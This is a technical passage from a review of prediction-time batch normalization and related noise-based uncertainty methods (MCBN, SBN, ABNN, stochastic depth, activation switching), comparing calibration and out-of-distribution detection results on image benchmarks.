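
The benefit can also disappear on corruptions where the method usually helps. Nado and colleagues tested an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, trained with the Noisy Student procedure on 300 million additional images. On ImageNet-C, it was less accurate and worse calibrated with test-batch statistics than with running statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 networks trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet. The table gives their mCE alongside that of two networks trained without the Instagram images.

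| Network and training | Running statistics | Test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Larger ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Nado and colleagues suggest that the enormous collection already contained many images resembling the corruptions. If so, the running statistics would include more relevant information than a small test batch can provide. This explanation is incomplete, because the experiments with mixed batches show that an average over many kinds of images may not fit any one of them.

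Schneider and colleagues propose that large-scale pre-training removes much of the shift in the activations. If a network's filters respond to a foggy street much as they do to a clear one, the channel means barely change and new statistics have little to correct. The method's other effects, such as sampling noise, could then make the predictions slightly worse.

Robustness alone does not explain why adaptation failed to help the larger Instagram network. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had about the same mCE before adaptation, yet it improved by 6.5 points while the Instagram network got worse by 1.6. The DeepAugment and AugMix network may have learned to recognize objects despite changed activations, whereas the Instagram network may have learned to keep the activations stable. Comparing the channel means and variances of both networks on clean and corrupted images would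 test this.

The size of the collection may not be the only cause either. Schneider and colleagues also tested SimCLRv2 networks, which first learn from ImageNet images without labels. New statistics improved the mCE of the 50-layer network from 72.4% to 68.0% and the 101-layer network from 66.6% to 65.1%, but worsened the 152-layer network from 63.7% to 64.2%. These networks weren't trained on a billion images, so their training method or size must also affect how much they gain. With ordinary training, the 152-layer network gained more than 11 points, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the worse result.

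## Whether the method recognises unfamiliar images

Prediction-time batch normalization helps with foggy images because it removes much of the fog's effect on the activations. If a batch instead contains objects from classes the network never learned, the same step may remove the evidence that they are unfamiliar. How much this matters depends on which of three tasks the system has to do:

- **Calibrated confidence on shifted images of known classes.** The classifier should still answer, with confidence that matches its accuracy.
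- **Detecting that a batch has shifted.** A single alarm for the whole batch is enough.
- **Rejecting single images of unknown classes.** The system has to pick out each unfamiliar image, whatever else is in the batch.

Nado and colleagues designed the method to produce calibrated confidence and tested it only on known classes. They call earlier work on detecting unfamiliar images complementary to theirs. Good results on ImageNet-C are therefore not evidence that the method can do the other two tasks.

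### A classifier given house numbers

Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 receives house numbers from SVHN. In one channel, the activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the training images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 for the house numbers. The table shows the values for a house number with an activation of 4.5, assuming one activation per image.

| Images that supply the statistics | Normalized value of the house number |
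|---|---|
| 500 house numbers, including this one | 1.0 |
| This house number and 499 ordinary images | 4.4 |
| Random batches of 32 training images | about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 |

In the batch of house numbers, the normalized value is 1.0, which any ordinary image might have. Confidence may not reveal the problem either. In the earlier cat and dog example, average confidence on clean images was 84%. If house numbers give that feature a Gaussian distribution, restoring its training mean and variance gives them an average confidence of 83%, although every answer is wrong. Weaker correlations between channels could lower their confidence.

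Among ordinary images, the house number keeps its extreme value because it hardly affects the batch statistics. The network then behaves almost as it would with running statistics, including any overconfidence. In a batch of only eight images, the house number would shift the statistics towards its own value and normalize to 2.2. The same picture can therefore look ordinary or extreme depending on the other images in the batch, which makes it hard to choose a confidence threshold for rejecting images.

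When the statistics come from training batches, as in MCBN, the extreme value remains. Its standard deviation is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for an activation of 1. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this case on SVHN, and Atanov and colleagues tested unfamiliar classes with sampled statistics.

The figures for the single channel come only from reasoning, but experiments have shown how extreme activations affect confidence. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images produce unusually high activations in some units just before the last layer, which can make the predictions overconfident. They capped these activations at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images. When confidence was used to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the cap raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, but only from 0.912 to 0.917 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

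Prediction-time batch normalization might similarly make a network less overconfident on a batch of house numbers, even though it hides how unusual their activations were. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) attributes the high activations to training statistics that do not fit the unfamiliar images. It considers using the images' own statistics as a thought experiment, but calls this impractical because it requires a batch of unfamiliar images.

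### The warning in the discarded statistics

To normalize the batch of house numbers, the network has to compute the batch's mean, which is 4, whereas the stored training mean is 0. A system could record this difference before normalization removes it.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well the differences between batch means and running means distinguish images of house numbers (SVHN) from CIFAR-10 images. They averaged the absolute differences over about 8,000 channels of a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. With only four images per batch, this average separated SVHN batches from CIFAR-10 batches with an AUC of 0.999, without training a detector. The same measure failed in an untrained network, even with eight images per batch, so the signal depends on features learned in training.

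If a network renormalizes at every layer, the early corrections will probably shrink the differences in later layers. This should matter little for house numbers, because Dong and colleagues' detector for them reached its best performance with only the first five layers. A system could therefore flag the batch and still classify it using test-batch statistics, with little extra computation.

The size of the difference does not indicate its cause. In the earlier example, fog moved a channel's mean by 6, more than the house numbers do here. The system should correct for the fog and reject the house numbers, but an alarm based only on the size of the difference would treat both the same way.

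### Estimating accuracy from the size of the shift

If the images are known to still belong to classes the model was trained on, the size of the shift can help estimate how many answers are wrong. Schneider and colleagues predicted error rates from the Wasserstein distance between training and test statistics, using a line fitted to the five severities of one corruption in each category.

They report that the predicted error rates are within about 1 to 2 percentage points of the actual rates for the same corruption and 5 to 15 points for other corruptions in its category. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, and its last column is for networks that use test-batch statistics.

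| Category | Fitted corruption | Other corruptions | Other corruptions, test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.7 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Digital | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Blur | 3.2 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| Weather | 5.5 | 11.2 | 7.8 |

The first column shows how well a line fits the five points used to draw it, so it is weak evidence about new corruptions. Even in that column, the gaps for blur and weather are larger than 1 to 2 points. The other columns are the fairer test. For running statistics, the predicted error was too low on average in all four categories, by 10 to 11 points for blur and weather.

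The estimate also depends on knowing the category of corruption. At a distance of 1.5, the fitted lines predict an error rate of 56% for blur but 39% for noise. It might be possible to infer the category from the statistics, since Schneider and colleagues found that corruptions from the same category changed them in similar ways, except in the digital category.

The last column is encouraging for prediction-time batch normalization, because the estimates are closer for networks that use the new statistics. The statistics can therefore both improve the predictions and indicate how far to trust them. However, Schneider and colleagues computed the distances from all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity, and a small batch would give noisier estimates. The lines also give no information about unfamiliar images, for which every answer is wrong whatever the distance.

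### Batch statistics in generative models

A generative model learns how probable different images are, without needing class labels. Models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, even though they were not trained on house numbers. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) found that switching to batch statistics can reverse this order.

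They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A higher number means a less probable image. The table gives their results for RealNVP, a generative model that can calculate an image's exact probability density.

| Training images | Test images | Running statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
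| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |

Batch statistics hardly changed the likelihoods of familiar images but made those of unfamiliar images far lower. Song and colleagues explain this with a small example in which every training point has a first coordinate close to −1 or +1 and a second coordinate of 0. Their model uses a Gaussian centred on 0, so it gives high probability to points near 0 even though none occurred in training. For unfamiliar points spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average log-likelihood is −1.92 with running statistics, compared with −2.84 for the training data.

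Prediction-time batch normalization divides the unfamiliar values by their own standard deviation, 0.29. This stretches them into less probable regions and lowers the log-likelihood to −2.38. That is still higher than −2.84, so the example explains why the likelihood falls but not why it fell far enough in real models to reverse the order.

The result does not apply directly to classifiers. Stretching the activations can make images less probable in a generative model, but in a classifier it tends to enlarge the logits and raise confidence.

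Song and colleagues also developed a score for individual images:

1. Place the image in batches made up of 10% test images and 90% training images, and average its log-likelihood.
2. Repeat this with 90% test images and 10% training images.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Rank this difference among those of the training images. A high rank suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

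For the RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUC of 1.00 on SVHN and 0.98 on ImageNet images, while likelihood alone gave 0.07 and 0.51. Comparing running statistics with batches containing only 15% test images gave weaker results, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.74. PixelCNN++, another generative model, had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.62 at 15%. A larger share of test images did not always improve detection. One model trained on Fashion-MNIST detected MNIST digits with an AUC of 0.99 at 30% but only 0.56 at 50%.

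The score is for one image, but the other test images in its batches came from the same unfamiliar dataset. The experiment is therefore closer to detecting a shifted batch than to rejecting a single image. If the other test images were ordinary, the rest of the batch would be similar at both proportions, and the likelihood for a single house-number image would barely change.

### Detectors for single images

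Later detectors avoid this dependence by comparing each image separately with stored statistics. Dong and colleagues trained a small detector on the differences between one image's channel means and the running means. Training required unfamiliar images, so they made some by cutting CIFAR-10 images into 16 blocks and shuffling the blocks. The detector had an AUC of 0.996 on SVHN but only 0.901 on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR-10.

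The signal is not specific to batch normalization. Similar detectors worked with a Vision Transformer and with a VGG-19 network that had no batch normalization, after Dong and colleagues computed the training means separately. Batch normalization makes those means available without another pass through the training set.

The running means average over all classes, so even a typical picture of a bird may differ from them. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023) estimate separate means for each class without using training images. They make 2,500 synthetic images per class by adjusting random noise until the network assigns it to that class and its channel statistics match the running statistics. They then compare each new image with the means for its predicted class.

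On a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, these class means worked better than the running means. The table compares the method with ordinary confidence. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar images rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Score | AUC, SVHN | AUC, CIFAR-100 | Rejected, SVHN | Rejected, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.943 | 0.873 | 60% | 41% |
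| Class means | 0.988 | 0.911 | 95% | 59% |

House numbers are therefore an easy test. Even with class means, the detector accepted about two-fifths of the CIFAR-100 images, although none belonged to a class used in training.

Another solution is to build the whole batch from one image. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) cuts 64 random patches from each image and normalizes them together, because mixing familiar and unfamiliar images would distort the statistics. In the house-number example, a batch of half house numbers and half ordinary images would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.15. A typical house number would normalize to 0.93 and a typical ordinary image to −0.93, so both would be equally far from zero.

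They trained their detector to distinguish real patches from imitations made by another network, not to classify objects, and it averages its scores over the 64 patches. When they tested whole images instead of patches, the detector could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using batch statistics but not running statistics. This is direct evidence that batch statistics can reveal unfamiliar images, but it comes only from a network trained to judge whether images are real.

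With ImageNet as the familiar set, the patch-based detector had AUCs of 0.958 and 0.943 on two sets of images showing unfamiliar but similar objects, the best results in the comparison. It also detected the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, with an AUC reported as 0.972 in the main results and 0.955 in the abstract. Those images still show known classes, so a system that rejected everything the detector flagged would discard many images that prediction-time batch normalization could help a classifier label correctly.

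## Sampling normalization noise without extra batches

MCBN takes its random statistics from training batches, so its users must keep either the training images or a collection of those statistics. Later methods produce a similar spread from a few numbers per channel. Some also work in transformers, which usually have no batch statistics to sample.

### Stochastic Batch Normalization

In Stochastic Batch Normalization (SBN), Atanov and colleagues fit two distributions to each channel and sample from those instead of from training images:

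1. Pass training batches through the network and record the mean and standard deviation of every channel.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each channel's means and a log-normal distribution to its standard deviations.
3. For each prediction pass, draw a new mean and standard deviation for every channel and normalize the image with them.
4. Average the class probabilities over the passes.

The sampled standard deviations are always positive because they come from a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms are Gaussian. Fitting requires only a few moving averages per channel and leaves the weights unchanged, so SBN works with any network already trained with batch normalization.

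The channel in the earlier example has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. For batches of 32, the batch means have a standard deviation of 0.35, and the logarithms of the batch standard deviations vary by about 0.125 around ln 2. If a draw gives a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 2.2, an activation of 7 normalizes to 1.23 instead of 1.5.

SBN stores four numbers per channel, or about 4,500 for the 32-layer network in the MCBN experiment, compared with roughly 290,000 for 128 stored sets of statistics. Atanov and colleagues emphasize that SBN avoids the need to process a new training batch for every pass. Stored sets avoid this too, so SBN's advantage over them is that it uses less memory. Both methods still need many passes per image.

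SBN's compression loses the correlations between channels because it draws every channel independently. In a real batch, several unusually dark pictures would shift many channels at once. For the earlier sum of ten features with pairwise correlations of 0.5, independent draws would reduce the standard deviation from 7.4 to 3.2. Across layers, independent draws can instead make the spread too large, because an independently drawn mean does not partly cancel a shift from the previous layer, as a real batch's mean does. SBN's spread could therefore be smaller or larger than MCBN's. Atanov and colleagues checked the fit one channel at a time and did not compare the resulting predictions with MCBN's.

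### Noise as part of the model

Atanov and colleagues also justify the noise differently from Teye and colleagues. They do not look for a posterior over the batch statistics. Instead, they treat the statistics as random noise that belongs to the model, whose prediction is the average

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\sigma}\bigl[p(y\mid x,\mu,\sigma)\bigr]$$

Ordinary training with batch normalization maximizes the average logarithm for one random draw, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

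$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\sigma}\bigl[\ln p(y\mid x,\mu,\sigma)\bigr]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\sigma}\bigl[p(y\mid x,\mu,\sigma)\bigr]$$

Training therefore raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the averaged prediction. If two draws give the true class probabilities of 67% and 55%, the average of their logs is −0.499 and the log of their average is −0.494, so the bound is close when the spread is small.

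This argument needs no prior, so it avoids the difficulties with weight decay, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It gives a reason to average over the noise at prediction time, since running statistics only approximate that average, but no reason to interpret the spread as epistemic uncertainty. As with MCBN, the batch size sets the amount of noise.

### SBN on unfamiliar letters and classes

Atanov and colleagues tested SBN alone and combined with dropout and with ensembles of six networks. They trained LeNet-5 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and measured the entropy of its predictions on notMNIST, which contains letters. For a harder test, they trained VGG-11 and an 18-layer residual network on five randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 and used images from the other five as unfamiliar inputs.

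Adding SBN to dropout or to an ensemble raised the entropy on unfamiliar images, as it should. It also improved the negative log-likelihood on familiar test images, as the table shows.

| Network | SBN alone | Dropout | Dropout with SBN | Ensemble | Ensemble with SBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| VGG-11, five classes | 0.302 | 0.155 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
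| ResNet-18, five classes | 0.255 | not tested | not tested | 0.138 | 0.110 |

The largest gain was 20%, for the ResNet-18 ensemble. Error rates changed by at most 0.06 percentage points, so almost all of the improvement came from better probabilities rather than more correct predictions. Temperature scaling might have achieved some of the same gain, but the comparison does not include it.

On its own, SBN was more overconfident than dropout or the ensemble. With VGG-11, SBN misclassified 5.8% of the images and dropout 5.3%, yet SBN's negative log-likelihood was almost twice dropout's. This fits Shekhovtsov and Flach's finding that batch normalization produces much less noise in most layers than a Bayesian fit would give. The table leaves out ordinary prediction, in which one network uses its running statistics, so SBN may still have improved on that.

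### Why transformers need another source of noise

A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called its features. Layer normalization, which most transformers use, computes the mean and standard deviation over the features of a single patch, so the other images in the batch don't affect the result. For a patch with features 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the normalized values are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

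According to PyTorch's documentation, the layer computes these statistics from its input in both training and evaluation, so it has no running statistics to replace. Resampling the batch would give an MCBN spread of exactly zero, and normalizing with the test batch would change nothing.

Layer normalization does not correct a shared shift by itself either. If fog raises the fourth feature by 4 in every patch, the example becomes 1, 2, 3 and 10, which normalizes to −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, so the fog changes all four values. Normalizing the fourth feature with batch statistics would have removed the increase.

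A transformer also has no batch noise from training that a method like SBN could measure and reproduce, so someone has to add the noise and choose its strength.

### One pass instead of many

*MC Layer Normalization for Calibrated Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2024) proposes a replacement for the layer normalization module that adds an uncertainty estimate. Like MCBN, the method has an approximately Bayesian motivation, but it approximates the average over random draws in one pass, so it adds little computation.

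A standard formula for two classes, which is not specific to this module, illustrates how one pass can replace many. Suppose noise gives the difference between the two logits a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average probability of the first class is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-m\big/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\right)}$$

With $m=2$, the probability is 88% without noise and averages 78% when $v=4$. A network that can calculate both $m$ and $v$ gets the averaged confidence without sampling. The square root acts as a temperature, which is 1.6 here and can differ from image to image.

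The paper tests the module as a replacement for MC dropout and prediction-time batch normalization on established out-of-distribution image benchmarks. It describes the module's accuracy and calibration as competitive. Even roughly equal performance would be useful, because MC dropout needs many passes and prediction-time batch normalization needs a batch of similar images. The paper also applies the module to tasks and architectures that do not suit the older methods.

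### Noise on the learned scale

Franchi, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Make Me a BNN*, add noise to the scale $\gamma$ that follows normalization. Their Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network (ABNN) replaces every normalization layer of a trained network with

$$y=\gamma\,(1+\varepsilon)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can come from batch, layer or instance normalization, so the method also works in transformers.

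At the strength given in the formula, the noise is large. A normalized activation of 1.5 with a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 becomes 4 + 3ε, and in 16% of draws the factor 1 + ε is negative. Batches of 32 vary the scale by only about 12.5%. A network trained without such strong noise would probably perform badly with it, so ABNN includes a short period of further training:

1. Start from a trained network and copy its scales and shifts into the new layers.
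2. Train only the scales and shifts for a few more epochs, with the noise switched on.
3. Repeat step 2 from the same starting point, usually to obtain three or four versions. Each version gives extra weight to a different random selection of classes, so that the versions do not become too similar.
4. At prediction time, draw the noise several times for each version and average all the predictions.

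Training is much simpler with noise on the scales than with noise on the weights. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights but only 64 scales. Franchi and colleagues found that ABNN's gradients varied less than those of a conventional Bayesian neural network. However, the training objective does not adjust the variance of ε, so ABNN, like MCBN, does not learn the right amount of noise.

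The comparison includes MCBN and uses SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset. The table gives results for a 50-layer residual network, using three ABNN versions with three noise draws each.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-100, ECE | CIFAR-100, AUC | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 3.1% | 0.919 | 8.9% | 0.779 | 1.7 |
| MC dropout | 1.9% | 0.869 | 3.9% | 0.771 | 1.7 |
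| MCBN | 0.7% | 0.926 | 2.8% | 0.775 | 1.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.8% | 0.947 | 2.6% | 0.808 | 6.8 |
| ABNN | 1.0% | 0.939 | 4.5% | 0.820 | 2.0 |

MCBN did surprisingly well on calibration. It had a lower ECE than ABNN here and with a Wide ResNet on both datasets, although it needs no further training. Its improvement over the unmodified network is far larger than Kim and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100. It also had a lower ECE than MC dropout in three of the four network-dataset combinations, whereas Atanov and colleagues found SBN more overconfident than dropout. Batch size and dropout rate both control the amount of noise, so different settings could explain much of this disagreement.

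The table also helps show how much MCBN improves the detection of unfamiliar images, which Kim and colleagues' results left open. With the 50-layer network it made almost no difference, raising the AUC by 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and lowering it by 0.004 on CIFAR-100. But Franchi and colleagues ranked images by the confidence of the averaged prediction, and ranking them by mutual information could give a different result.

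ABNN separated the unfamiliar images better than MCBN, most clearly with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where its AUC was 0.787 and MCBN's was 0.678. Part of this advantage may come from averaging three separately trained versions. Franchi and colleagues found that using several versions improves the uncertainty estimates, though the versions are less diverse than the members of a deep ensemble. ABNN's results varied about five times as much between runs as a single network's.

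For a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, ABNN lowered the ECE from 5.2% to 4.3%. It raised the AUC for detecting texture images from 0.841 to 0.854, close to the deep ensemble's 0.855. These modest gains show that noise in the normalization layers can improve uncertainty estimates without batch statistics. The experiments used unfamiliar images and clean images of known classes, so they did not test whether ABNN stays calibrated under corruptions such as fog or blur.

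### Skipping blocks and switching activation functions

Two papers from 2026 obtain a spread of predictions from parts of the network other than the normalization layers. Neither tests MCBN or SBN, so their results can be compared with normalization noise only indirectly, through methods that also appear in other comparisons.

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) randomly skip whole blocks of layers. A residual block adds its output to its input, so the signal can still pass when the block is skipped. They compared the method with MC dropout and with DropBlock, which removes connected regions of a channel, on object detection in photographs. The table gives the results for stochastic depth and MC dropout. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds and labels objects. The area under the accuracy–rejection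 curve (AUARC) is higher when discarding the most uncertain detections removes more of the mistakes.

| Detector and method | mAP | ECE | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, MC dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN, stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x, MC dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x, stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx, MC dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
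| RT-DETRx, stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Stochastic depth ranked mistakes better but was slightly less accurate. The rows differ in more than the type of noise because each uses the best settings found for its method, including different noise levels, layers and confidence thresholds for some detectors.

With too little further training, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 1%. Batch normalization has an advantage here because the network has already trained with the noise that MCBN and SBN reproduce. Results on drawings, cartoons and other shifted images were less favourable to sampling in general. Accuracy fell sharply under all the methods, while predictive entropy rose only slightly.

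*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) instead varies the function applied to each activation. In every pass, each unit randomly applies either the network's usual function, such as ReLU, or a smoother alternative, SiLU. The network trains with this switching and makes five passes per prediction. The table gives results for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset. Test-time augmentation averages predictions for cropped and flipped copies of the image.

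| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 93.5% | 0.011 | 0.842 |
| Test-time augmentation | 94.2% | 0.011 | 0.936 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 94.9% | 0.009 | 0.919 |
| Activation switching | 94.6% | 0.009 | 0.951 |

MC dropout is a weak baseline for this task. In Franchi and colleagues' experiment with the 50-layer network, it detected house numbers less well than the unmodified network did. Switching's large lead over MC dropout is therefore less informative than its smaller lead over test-time augmentation.

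Sarhangzadeh and colleagues attribute their results to keeping every feature, whereas dropout deletes some at random. If that is the reason, normalization noise should have the same advantage, since it shifts and rescales features without deleting them. However, it shares one random draw across each channel. When Sarhangzadeh and colleagues made their switching share one draw per channel, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.7% and the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.162 to 0.200.

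The methods also differ in how their noise changes at extreme activations. The next table gives the standard deviation of each method's output, calculated from its formula for a single unit with scale 1 and shift 0. The batch-noise and ABNN values are calculated before ReLU.

| Source of noise | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training batches of 32 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| ABNN | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
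| Dropout of 20% | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Switching between ReLU and SiLU | 0 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Batch noise, ABNN and dropout all vary an extreme activation more than an ordinary one. Switching between ReLU and SiLU varies it less, because the two functions give nearly the same value when $z$ is large. Switching still separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images better than dropout did. Detecting unfamiliar images therefore doesn't require larger noise at extreme activations, although such noise seemed a natural advantage of MCBN. How the later layers process the noise and how the network learned to tolerate it may matter more.
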